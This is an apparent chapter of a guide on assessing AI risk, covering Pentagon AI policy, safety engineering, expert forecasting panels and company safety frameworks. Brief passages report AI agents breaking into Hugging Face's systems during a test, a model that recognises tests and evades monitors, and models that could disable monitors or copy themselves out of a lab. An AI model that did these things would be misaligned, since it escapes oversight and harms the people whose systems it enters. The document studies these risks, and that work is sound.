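The Defense AI Guide on Risk covers AI in general, but in December 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) released a toolkit specifically for generative AI. According to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), the toolkit shares much of its content with the Responsible AI Toolkit of November 2023 but adds new questions and 33 tools. The most useful addition may be a guide that helps staff decide whether generative AI suits the task. The headquarters might find, for example, that ordinary route-planning software would work just as well and be easier to test.

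The Pentagon's guide to AI cybersecurity (DoD, 2025) covers attacks on the AI system itself and matches threats at each stage of the system's life to protective measures. For the planning assistant, this would include checking whether an enemy could alter its data or cut it off when staff needed it. Each part of the department sets its own tolerance for risk. The guide leaves questions about how well the AI must perform to the Responsible AI Toolkit, so an assistant could be very secure and still give bad advice.

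The measures in the cybersecurity guide are mostly recommendations, but all the department's systems must be assessed and officially authorised before use. A team that departs from the usual security measures must record this in the system's security plan, so that the authorising official knows about it.

### Which documents still apply?

Pentagon policy changed considerably in 2026. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) describes a six-page strategy from January, built around seven "pace-setting projects". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* covers a speech in which Hegseth listed "test and evaluation" among the barriers that the department now treats as operational risks. He had set up a team that could waive some requirements not set by statute.

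The June memorandum went further, rescinding the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum-25 "and associated guidance" and ordering defence and intelligence agencies to update all their relevant AI policies. It gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to revise Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described that update as pending. The memorandum also set a deadline of 3 October for standard methods of testing AI in national security, but it allows agencies to keep them classified.

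The older guides remained available. In February 2026, the CDAO was still offering the Responsible AI Toolkit, now with the "DoW AI Ethical Principles", so the headline that ethics were out was at least premature. CDAO's *Resources* still listed the 2023 and 2024 toolkits in June. However, a listing does not show that a document is still in force. In August, CDAO's *Risk Management*, a reading list for units preparing to use AI, still included a governance framework that had accompanied the rescinded Biden memorandum.

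That August list also included NIST's framework, its generative AI profile and the department's instruction on authorising systems, but not the Defense AI Guide on Risk. The instruction has the firmest standing because it is mandatory. The toolkits and the cybersecurity guide remain useful as advice, at least until the updates ordered in the June memorandum replace them. The Defense AI Guide on Risk was always voluntary, so a unit can still use it, but a supplier can't assume that anyone will ask for its scores.

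The Pentagon has also issued newer, narrower guidance. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September. A military team that used the coding model to write software would need to consult it.

Commentators disagree about the direction of the June memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first", while the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* emphasises restrictions that the administration's earlier directives lacked, such as a ban on using AI for unlawful surveillance. The text supports both readings, since it calls for frontier models "without delay" and also for rigorous testing. But a ban on unlawful surveillance doesn't make a planning assistant more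 reliable, and test methods matter more for that. US senator Gallego (2026) raised concerns about testing in a letter to Hegseth, asking how the department would protect troops and allies if a new Directive 3000.09 shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force.

### Two ideas of safety

Engineers had methods for showing that a dangerous system was safe enough long before frontier models existed. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers are replacing these methods with looser ones, a practice they call "safety revisionism". Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is often critical of the AI industry.

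Khlaaf and West write that safety in traditional engineering means preventing a system from harming people, the environment or important assets. Under the Pentagon's safety standard, MIL-STD-882, engineers eliminate hazards where possible and minimise the remaining risk. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Before engineers can write one, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and West want elected representatives, regulators and the public to take part in that decision, and engineers to measure the risk.

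AI developers use some of the same words differently. By "safety", they often mean that a model follows human intentions or lacks certain dangerous capabilities. Khlaaf and West give the example of a claim that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", which is hard to test because the developer doesn't define the catastrophe or give an acceptable probability. They worry that military officials who see a familiar term such as "safety case" will assume the evidence meets the standard they are used to.

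One common numerical scale for safety sets strict limits. It has four *safety integrity levels*, based on how often a protective function may fail when needed. At the lowest level, the function may fail between 1% and 10% of the time, and at the highest, between 0.001% and 0.01%. These figures measure something narrower than the probabilities in the Defense AI Guide on Risk, but all four levels would fit inside the guide's "very unlikely" band.

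Khlaaf and West's second objection is that a model's score on general puzzles is poor evidence that it can help select targets or plan an operation. Aviation authorities, similarly, certify an aircraft design against requirements for that type of aircraft, and no general test would do for every vehicle. Assessors have to check that the system meets its specification (*verification*) and that it does its job in real conditions without unacceptable risk (*validation*).

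A general-purpose model has no specification of this kind. Its developer didn't design it to plan convoys, and nobody can list everything that staff might ask it to do on GenAI.mil. A defender of capability evaluations could therefore reply that the older standards can't be applied to the model itself, and that testing for dangerous abilities is better than waiting for a specification that will never exist. Khlaaf and West would conclude instead that nobody can show a system is safe enough for a task on which lives depend without being able to specify what the system is for.

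The headquarters can specify what the planning assistant has to do. It might require the assistant to use no report more than six hours old, show its sources, and recommend a closed road in fewer than one in 10,000 cases. Engineers can then test the assistant against those requirements, whatever else the underlying model can do. They can't test a chatbot this way when three million people use it for tasks they choose themselves, so the armed forces would need to restrict what staff may do with it.

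Such a specification would still miss some dangers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were supposed to be taking a test, and checking how well they did the assigned task would not have measured their ability to break into other people's computers. In 2025, Khlaaf and West called worries about autonomous behaviour speculative, but later events have weakened that part of their argument. They also present such worries as a pretext for faster adoption, but similar worries led OpenAI to pause training in September 2026.

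Their warning about weaker testing has more support, though developers' vocabulary may not be the main cause. Hegseth called test and evaluation a barrier without redefining safety. Some officials have tried to connect the two traditions. Johnson (2025), the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, listed a mapping to MIL-STD-882E, the standard's current version, among additional features of the Responsible AI Toolkit. The June memorandum keeps the traditional vocabulary, defining reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", which only makes sense if someone has written down the requirements and the conditions.

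### Harm from authorised use

A profile that concentrates on misuse covers what a criminal or hostile state could do with a model. But the planning assistant could cause serious harm without anyone misusing it. Authorised staff are using it for a lawful purpose, and it may be trying to do exactly what they asked.

The simplest problem is *reliability*. Military tools often work in a chain, so small errors accumulate. Suppose the assistant has to translate an intercepted message, identify the place it mentions, and find that place on a map. If it is right 95% of the time at each step and the errors are independent, its chance of getting all three right is

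$$0.95^3\approx 86\%$$

A system with several steps could be wrong about one time in seven, even if each step looked good in a separate test. Khlaaf and West write that Israel's military used foundation models in Gaza to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, despite evidence that such models were less accurate in Arabic. They also describe an algorithm that estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data. It didn't account for phones that were switched off or children who didn't have one, and more accurate phone data would not have corrected that error.

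Assessors also cannot check a model's answers to some military questions. They may never learn, for example, whether an enemy commander really planned to attack. Hegseth's memo calls for models that give "objectively truthful responses", but a technology leader quoted by R Street asked what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions.

*Over-trust*, or automation bias, is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. It can make a more accurate tool more dangerous. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 recommendations a month, of which 2% are wrong, and wary staff catch 90% of the errors, so two bad recommendations get through. A newer assistant is wrong only 1% of the time, but staff trust it more and catch only 40% of its errors, so six get through. Testing the model alone would show only that the error rate had halved.

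Requiring a human to approve each recommendation is only as good a safeguard as the human's checking. For uses such as military decision support, the Federation of American Scientists recommends *human-factors testing*, which studies how people work with a system. It also recommends independent reviews, logs that investigators can examine, and stricter approval for riskier uses. A headquarters could occasionally insert a known error in a training exercise and record how many staff notice it. It should repeat the exercise after several months, when staff are used to the AI assistant and perhaps tired.

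*Escalation* is harder to test. Suppose the headquarters also uses the model to search incoming reports for signs of an imminent attack, and one report in 10,000 describes real preparations. If the model flags 99% of the real cases and 1% of the harmless ones, it would produce about 100 false alarms for every real one, so a given alarm would have only about a 1% chance of being right. Staff would probably learn to check alarms in peacetime, but in a crisis, with a few minutes to decide, they might move forces in response to a false one. The other side's warning system could then correctly detect that movement and classify it as preparation for an attack.

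The Defense AI Guide on Risk covers these dangers, since its operational group includes the interaction between people and machines and its political group includes international relations. But a war that starts by mistake would probably be rated extreme and very unlikely, with a score of 4. The headquarters would learn more from an exercise that measured how long staff took to check an alarm and how often they asked for a second source. The exercise couldn't include the other side's warning system, so the profile should list interaction with that system as untested.

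## How can judgements from different kinds of experts be combined?

Intelligence analysts, model testers and a payment system's engineers each know part of what an attack on the system would involve. None of them alone can estimate the chance of a successful attack, so whoever writes the risk profile has to combine their judgements.

### Four ways to consult experts

The cheapest method is a one-off *survey*. AI Impacts, a think tank, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who on average put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5%, according to IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024). Surveys can also cover safeguards. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 76 experts assessed 27 measures and thought many of them both effective and technically feasible. But people who answer a one-off survey don't hear each other's reasons,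 so if half of them misread a question, the organisers may mistake the confusion for disagreement.

The *Delphi method* repeats the survey. Experts answer anonymously and give reasons, the organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the comments, and the experts can then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a prominent expert. The extra rounds can clear up misunderstandings, though some people may also move towards the group's answer without learning anything.

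A *forecasting panel* predicts whether events will happen by a given date, so the organisers can later check who was right. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts, the general public, and *superforecasters*, who have a record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, also repeats some questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains that the eighth wave repeated a question from summer 2025 for the first time, to see how views had changed.

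In a *facilitated roundtable*, a moderator guides experts through a discussion of a problem. The experts may discover that two fields use the same word differently, or think of a danger that nobody had put in a questionnaire. Roundtables are less suitable for producing numerical estimates, because a senior or talkative participant can sway the others.

### The Australian stress test

In 2025, the Australian charity Good Ancestors asked 64 experts to assess five threats from general-purpose AI. The experts' fields included AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law. The charity used the likelihood-and-impact method from Britain's national risk assessment.

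The likelihood question was about "moderate" or greater harm in Australia within five years, meaning more than nine deaths or more than A$20 million in economic cost. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025) gives these results:

| Threat | Experts who thought moderate or greater harm likely (a chance of 55% or more) | Experts who expected at least 41 deaths or A$200 million in costs if it happened |
|---|---|---|
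| Unreliable agents, which make mistakes or invent results | 71% | 48% |
| Misuse of open-weight models | 52% | 67% |
| Unauthorised actions by agents | 47% | 43% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% |

The experts chose from bands of probability, and the organisers reported the median, or middle, answer. The Strategist reports that the median was 40–50% for access to dangerous capabilities and 10–20% for loss of control. The median for open-weight misuse was in a higher band, "likely or probable", but only about 33 of the 64 experts chose that band or a higher one, so the median would have dropped if two of them had chosen the band below it.

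The experts gave top priority to access to dangerous capabilities, although they thought two other threats were more likely to cause moderate harm. For the top-priority threat, their median severity estimate was 201–1,000 deaths or A$2–20 billion in damage a year. Their 40–50% probability is for harm above a much lower threshold, so the two estimates can't be combined into a 40–50% chance of hundreds of deaths. The experts also estimated "potential" severity, which some may have taken to mean the worst plausible case, and the harm could be entirely financial.

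### The MIT Delphi study

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran a larger study between September and November 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert estimated severity only for risks in their own fields, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

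For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who thought a catastrophe had a one in ten chance would give the catastrophic level 10 points. In later rounds, the experts saw the comments and charts of everyone's answers. Their own earlier answers were already filled in, which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged.

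The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations carried on as they were. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for cyberattacks and weapons. In a second scenario, organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. These two estimates then fell to 12%, but five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The organisers deliberately kept the description of these efforts short, so one expert may have imagined strict licensing and another a voluntary code.

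"Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The research group MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level that any kind of harm would reach, so a loss of more than $100 billion would count as catastrophic even if nobody died.

The percentages are means, which a few very high estimates can raise a lot. If eight experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and two put it at 90%, the mean is 19.6% but the median is 2%. Saeri and colleagues say that their experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, so a mean of 21% may not be close to a typical panellist's estimate.

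Adding up the risks is also difficult. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be

$$1-0.9^{18}\approx 85\%$$

The risks aren't independent, and the categories overlap. An attack with a biological weapon that AI helped to design could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons". If the categories overlapped completely, the chance of at least one risk occurring could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any one risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for an overall probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one.

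### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

In the ninth wave of the forecasting panel, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, participants estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives median estimates of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

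The institute also reports a 50% chance by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031, but these dates are conditional. They show when the forecasters think the event would happen *if* it happens at all. To get the experts' overall probability for each date, one has to multiply by 62%:

$$0.62\times 0.50=31\%\ \text{by 2035},\qquad 0.62\times 0.25\approx 16\%\ \text{by 2031}$$

These figures are approximate, because multiplying the median answers to two questions doesn't always give the median of the experts' combined answers. Still, someone who missed the condition would overstate the near-term risk by more than half.

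Another question was about a far larger disaster, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Here the institute asked for separate forecasts depending on how fast AI progresses by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert forecasts were:

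| Disaster by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute says rapid progress makes such a catastrophe roughly five times as likely. That fits the figures for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. These figures are for separate scenarios, and the panel's overall estimate would also depend on how likely each scenario is. If the two scenarios were equally likely and the only possibilities, the chance by 2030 would be 0.54%.

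### How much do the definitions explain?

The estimates run from 0.08% to 62%, but they answer very different questions.

| | Stress test | Delphi study | Forecasting panel: harm event | Forecasting panel: catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | One of five AI threats causes harm in Australia | One of 24 AI risks causes harm anywhere | An AI-driven event causes harm anywhere | AI directly causes a global catastrophe |
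| Harm threshold | More than 9 deaths or A$20 million | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or other harm such as global democratic collapse | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years |
| Period | Five years from 2025 | Five years to 2030 | Until the end of 2050 | Until 2030 |
| Panel | 64 experts in AI, policy, security and law | 272 AI risk experts, 34–163 for each risk | AI experts | AI experts |
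| Averaging method | Median band | Mean | Median | Median |
| Result | 40–50% for dangerous capabilities, 10–20% for loss of control | At least 10% for 18 risks | 62% | 0.08% or 1%, depending on the pace of progress |

Different definitions explain most of the spread. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, roughly 800 times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths, and the Delphi experts could also count purely financial disasters. Saeri and colleagues similarly explain why earlier forecasting tournaments, which also used 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030. Much of the gap between 62% and the other figures comes from the longer period, since the same experts' forecast for 2031 is only about 16%.

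The two middle columns are harder to reconcile. The forecasting panel gave a probability of about 16% by 2031 for AI-driven events of every kind, while the Delphi experts gave 21.5% by 2030 for dangerous capabilities alone. The panel's figure should be the higher one, because any single AI-driven event that killed a million people or cost $100 billion would also count as a harm event for the panel, whose threshold is only 50 deaths.

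Other parts of the definitions could explain this. The Delphi experts could include political harms such as a permanent authoritarian government. They may also have added up losses over several years, whereas the forecasting panel's question was about an event. Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, so five such years would come to more than $100 billion, although AI would be responsible for only part of it. The Delphi study also used means, which probably raised its figures. Its data are public, so another researcher could calculate the medians and see how much the difference shrinks.

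Some disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same definition. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger all estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The "concerned" group, all specialists in relevant fields, put it at 20%, and the "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. A difference of definition can't explain this gap. However, the groups were small and the organisers chose people who disagreed, so the gap doesn't show how far apart experts usually are.

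### The Federation of American Scientists' roundtables

The Federation of American Scientists used discussion instead of a questionnaire for the project behind *Converging Risks*. In 2025 and 2026, it held six roundtables with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and funded the project. The first four covered nuclear command and strategic stability, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and military decision-making. The fifth covered frontier systems and increasingly autonomous AI, and the sixth covered the connections between all these fields. Participants came from government, universities, AI companies, charities and the national security community.

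The federation wanted to bring together specialists who were mostly talking to their own colleagues. Nuclear experts concentrated on strategic stability and the systems that control nuclear weapons. Biosecurity experts worried about weapons design and the spread of dangerous information. Cybersecurity specialists worried about large-scale automated attacks. AI researchers debated how fast the technology was improving and how to test it. Officials had to deal with all of this at once, without a common language.

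Experts from different fields may understand the same phrase differently. A nuclear officer might take "loss of control" to mean that a commander can't reach the missile crews, while an AI researcher might take it to mean that a model has copied itself to computers outside the laboratory. If both rated it "unlikely", an assessor might record an agreement that didn't exist. Discussing an example for ten minutes would probably reveal the difference.

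The organisers didn't try to make the participants agree. The participants included people who saw AI as a "normal technology", people who expected "autonomous power", and people who thought much of the excitement was hype. The federation expects these groups to keep disagreeing in the near term because they rely on different evidence and historical comparisons. A joint statement would have had to leave out the disagreement or be so vague that everyone could sign it. With a shared vocabulary, an official can at least find out whether two advisers disagree about an attacker's skill or about what AI will be able to do in five years.

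The federation's report describes recurring themes but doesn't give the number of participants who held each view, so an assessor can't turn the roundtable discussions into a probability. Roundtables are probably most useful when assessors are still deciding which events to ask about.

### Combining the answers in a profile

The assessors should first define the event in enough detail for a stranger to tell whether it has happened. The forecasting panel gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Many people would call the order a restriction on AI, but the institute decided that it did not meet the survey's precise definition, because the models were already public.

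For the coding model, "a serious attack on a hospital" would be too vague. The assessors could ask for the probability that, during 2027, criminals using the model make patient records unavailable for more than 24 hours in at least one hospital in the country. They should also ask how likely the same event would be without the model.

Next, they should *ask each specialist only about the steps they know*. For the payment system, intelligence analysts could estimate the chance that a state-backed group makes a serious attempt this year. Engineers could then work with model testers to estimate the chance that such an attempt succeeds. Suppose the analysts' best guess is 4%, with a range of 2% to 6%, and the engineers' best guess is 10%, with a range of 5% to 20%. The best guesses give

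$$0.04\times 0.10=0.4\%$$

and the extremes give 0.1% and 1.2%.

Experts' estimates for different parts of an attack can be multiplied together only if the experts all have the same attack in mind. If the analysts are thinking of a large state agency and the engineers of a small criminal group, the product is meaningless. The assessors could hold a roundtable to agree on the scenario and then collect the numbers privately, as in a Delphi study. SaferAI's researchers used a similar breakdown for cyberattacks, asking experts to estimate the model's effect on each step.

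A profile should also *record disagreements and the reasons for them*. If four engineers think the payment system's backup would work and one doesn't, the dissenter may know about a fault the others have missed, which an average would hide. The forecasting panel's organisers read the written explanations as well as the numbers, and found that optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity died.

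Evidence can settle some disagreements but not others. In their results, Saeri and colleagues distinguish between who is exposed to a risk, which is mostly a factual question, and who should be responsible for it, which depends partly on values. For example, an inspection could settle an argument about whether a hospital's backups work, but not one about how many cancelled operations are acceptable.

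Finally, the assessors should *score the forecasts later*. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result:

$$\text{score}=(p-o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability the expert gave, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. If a hospital attack happens, an expert who gave it a 70% chance scores 0.09 and one who gave it 20% scores 0.64. One result may be luck, but after 50 questions the assessors would have a fair idea of whose judgement to trust.

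Scoring experts' forecasts works badly for rare catastrophes, since forecasts of 1% and 0.08% will both get nearly perfect scores if nothing happens by 2030. Assessors can partly address this by also asking experts about warning signs that can be checked sooner, such as whether an agent will break out of a test environment in the next year.

Conditional forecasts bring another complication. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 to reach $25 billion if AI progresses slowly until 2030, or $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. The FBI will publish its figure long before anyone knows which scenario has come true.

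Experts can also help choose the questions. In the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the forecasting panel, one of its organisers says they sometimes start with open-ended questions. For example, they asked the panel to list AI's limitations, then turned the most common answers into a precise forecasting question for the next wave. An assessor could do the same with the dangers that hospital staff mention most often.

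### Do panels only reflect who was invited?

People who are worried about AI are more likely to spend several hours on a study of its dangers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected their results. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, only 163 (20%) completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves.

If worried specialists are more likely to reply to a survey, its average can overstate the risk that specialists as a whole see. Suppose half of 1,000 specialists think a catastrophe has a 20% chance and half think 2%, so the average across all of them is 11%. If 30% of the worried half reply but only 10% of the others do, the survey's average will be 15.5%. That difference could move a risk across a threshold. But if nearly all specialists thought the chance was 0.1%, even very uneven response rates would be unlikely to produce an average of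 15%.

The mix of professions also matters. Among the Delphi experts whose employers are known, 102 worked at universities, 12 for governments and nine for frontier AI companies. The panel rated national security as one of the most vulnerable sectors, but the published breakdown doesn't show how many members had worked in it. A profile of the military planning assistant would need people who have run supply convoys, and a search of AI safety publications would find few of them.

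Panels also share members, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) names Greg Sadler as the stress test's lead author. Sadler is also a contributing author of the Delphi study, as are Malcolm Murray of SaferAI and both designers of the Credo AI template, Sherman and Eisenberg. Many of the study's contributing authors were on its panel. The organisers may also have interests in the results. Good Ancestors used its results to argue for an Australian AI safety institute and an AI Act, both of which it already supported.

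Despite these problems, the estimates still have some value. The assessors can publish who took part and give separate results for each group, as the Forecasting Research Institute does. They can also invite sceptics. If bank cybersecurity staff and researchers worried about extinction both rank the same attack as the most urgent, the relative size of the two groups matters less.

### Are experts good forecasters?

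Someone can know a lot about computer security and still be bad at estimating probabilities. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists on average put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, while superforecasters put it at 1%. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, cautions in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts like these. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

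The superforecasters could still be wrong. They earned their reputation on questions that were resolved fairly soon, and nobody has a record of predicting events 80 years ahead. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, which covers the same tournament, reports that AI specialists expected models to reach certain capabilities somewhat earlier than other participants did. AI has improved so quickly since 2022 that the earlier dates now look like the better guess. This gives some reason to trust the specialists on what models will be able to do, but not on whether people will die as a result.

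According to the summary, specialists and forecasters in the tournament disagreed much less about near-term developments in AI than about its risks. In the 2026 survey, superforecasters thought an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage was slightly more likely than the experts did. The choice between the two groups may therefore matter less for a risk profile that covers the next year or two than for a forecast of the next century.

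The assessors can use both specialists and forecasters, much as SaferAI's researchers would like to compare step-by-step estimates with direct ones. Specialists would estimate the probability of each step in an attack on the payment system, and forecasters would estimate the overall probability from similar past events. If the specialists' estimates multiply to 0.4% and the forecasters say 0.05%, the profile should give both numbers, and the assessors should ask the forecasters which step they think the specialists overestimated.

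## Who should write the profile, and what should depend on it?

Whoever writes a risk profile chooses the tests, the experts and the wording of the conclusion. The developer writes the profile for most frontier models. Its staff know the model best and can assess it months before anyone else sees it, but the company loses money if the profile delays a release.

### How a company's safety framework works

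Many large developers have a safety framework, a published document explaining what the company will do if one of its models proves dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks. All twelve include safeguards for deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development.

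Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts with the disasters the company wants to prevent, such as a cyberattack that kills many people or causes large financial losses. It then describes *threat scenarios*, which are ways AI could help cause such a disaster. In one, AI helps attackers break into an organisation with security typical of its kind, with much less money or time than they would otherwise need. Meta works out which abilities a model would need for this, such as mapping a complex network much faster than a human expert, and usually tests for them with the safeguards off. Meta starts with disasters because the ones it wants to prevent stay much the same, while models' capabilities change quickly.

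The test results place a model at one of three levels:

| Level | When a model reaches it | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model has relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Can release it, with safeguards that depend on the test results and the type of release |
| High | Releasing the model could substantially contribute to a scenario | Restricts access to the weights, and releases the model only after safeguards bring the risk down to moderate |
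| Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or release would "uniquely enable" one and no safeguard would prevent it | Restricts access to the weights further, and continues development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |

Suppose Meta had developed the coding model and found in testing that criminals could use it to shut down a whole region's hospitals for a tenth of the usual cost. Meta would probably rate the model High. Identity checks and monitoring might make a hosted version safe enough to release, but they wouldn't make an open-weight version any safer. So with the same rating, Meta could release the model as a hosted service but not with open weights.

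Loss of control is harder to fit into this scheme because nobody can list all the disasters it might cause. Meta therefore looks for failures of particular controls, such as when tests no longer predict how a model behaves in use, or when the model can evade or disable its monitors. Assessors can look for evidence of both. OpenAI's reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at recognising tests and at evading some monitors would be relevant to a profile written this way.

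Meta's criteria for including outcomes are much like the Frontier Model Forum's. One criterion is that the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy, which excludes harm that builds up gradually, as the harm from large-scale manipulation might. Meta leaves such harms to its other safety processes.

The scheme depends heavily on Meta's Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, whom the Chief AI Officer supervises. They decide which level a model has reached and whether the safeguards are good enough for release. Other teams review the evidence and the board oversees compliance, but the level definitions give no number for "substantially contribute" or "acceptable".

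Meta can also change the rules. In the earlier version, which METR quotes, Meta said "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. In the corresponding sentence of the new version, Meta promises only the measures in the table. But Meta made other parts stricter. It added loss of control to the risks covered, and a model can now reach the critical threshold if its further development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, even if it would not "uniquely enable" one. A reader would have to compare the two versions line by line to notice all these changes.

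### Grading the companies

Two organisations have graded developers on this kind of work. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They published all 780 scores, each with supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can point to the exact judgement it disputes.

The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion:

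| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

Most companies could therefore improve their governance a lot by copying their competitors. Copying would help much less with risk analysis, because no company had good methods for it.

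Most companies scored near zero for looking for unknown risks, and every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Their safeguards against loss of control were mostly plans for research. The median score was zero for having an executive whose job was to oversee risk. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development. This vague wording explains why METR found halting conditions in most of the frameworks while SaferAI gave the same companies low marks. METR checked whether a policy included such conditions, and SaferAI also considered how specific the commitments were.

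The study grades only what companies have written down, and a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company controls 18% of its risk. A company could do careful work that its framework doesn't mention, or break the promises in a strong one. The criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Siméon Campos of SaferAI led that work and also took part in the grading, so SaferAI was measuring companies against its own idea of good practice.

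The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers a wider set of practices. It uses 37 indicators in six areas, including test results, trials of how much a model helps people, whistleblower protection and military use. Seven experts graded nine companies on the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for two of the areas.

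| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Five of the nine companies got a better grade for their framework than for the risk assessments they carried out. Only Google DeepMind did better on assessments. The best grade in "existential safety", which covers companies' plans for keeping control of much more capable AI, was D+.

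The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approaches a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. This is understandable, because a company that pauses alone may lose customers without making the world much safer, but no company will pause if each waits for the others.

These grades have weaknesses too. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps the individual grades secret, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed on a C+ or it is the average of very different grades. Two of the indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Both show more about the company's openness and opinions than about how it handles a dangerous model. The institute stopped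 collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the break-in at Hugging Face in July.

Anthropic came first in both gradings, although the two cover different things and have only five companies in common. SaferAI's study doesn't include DeepSeek, which has no published framework, and the institute gave it a failing grade. The grades can help a hospital decide how far to trust a developer's account of its own model, but they don't measure what the coding model can do.

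### Outside assessors

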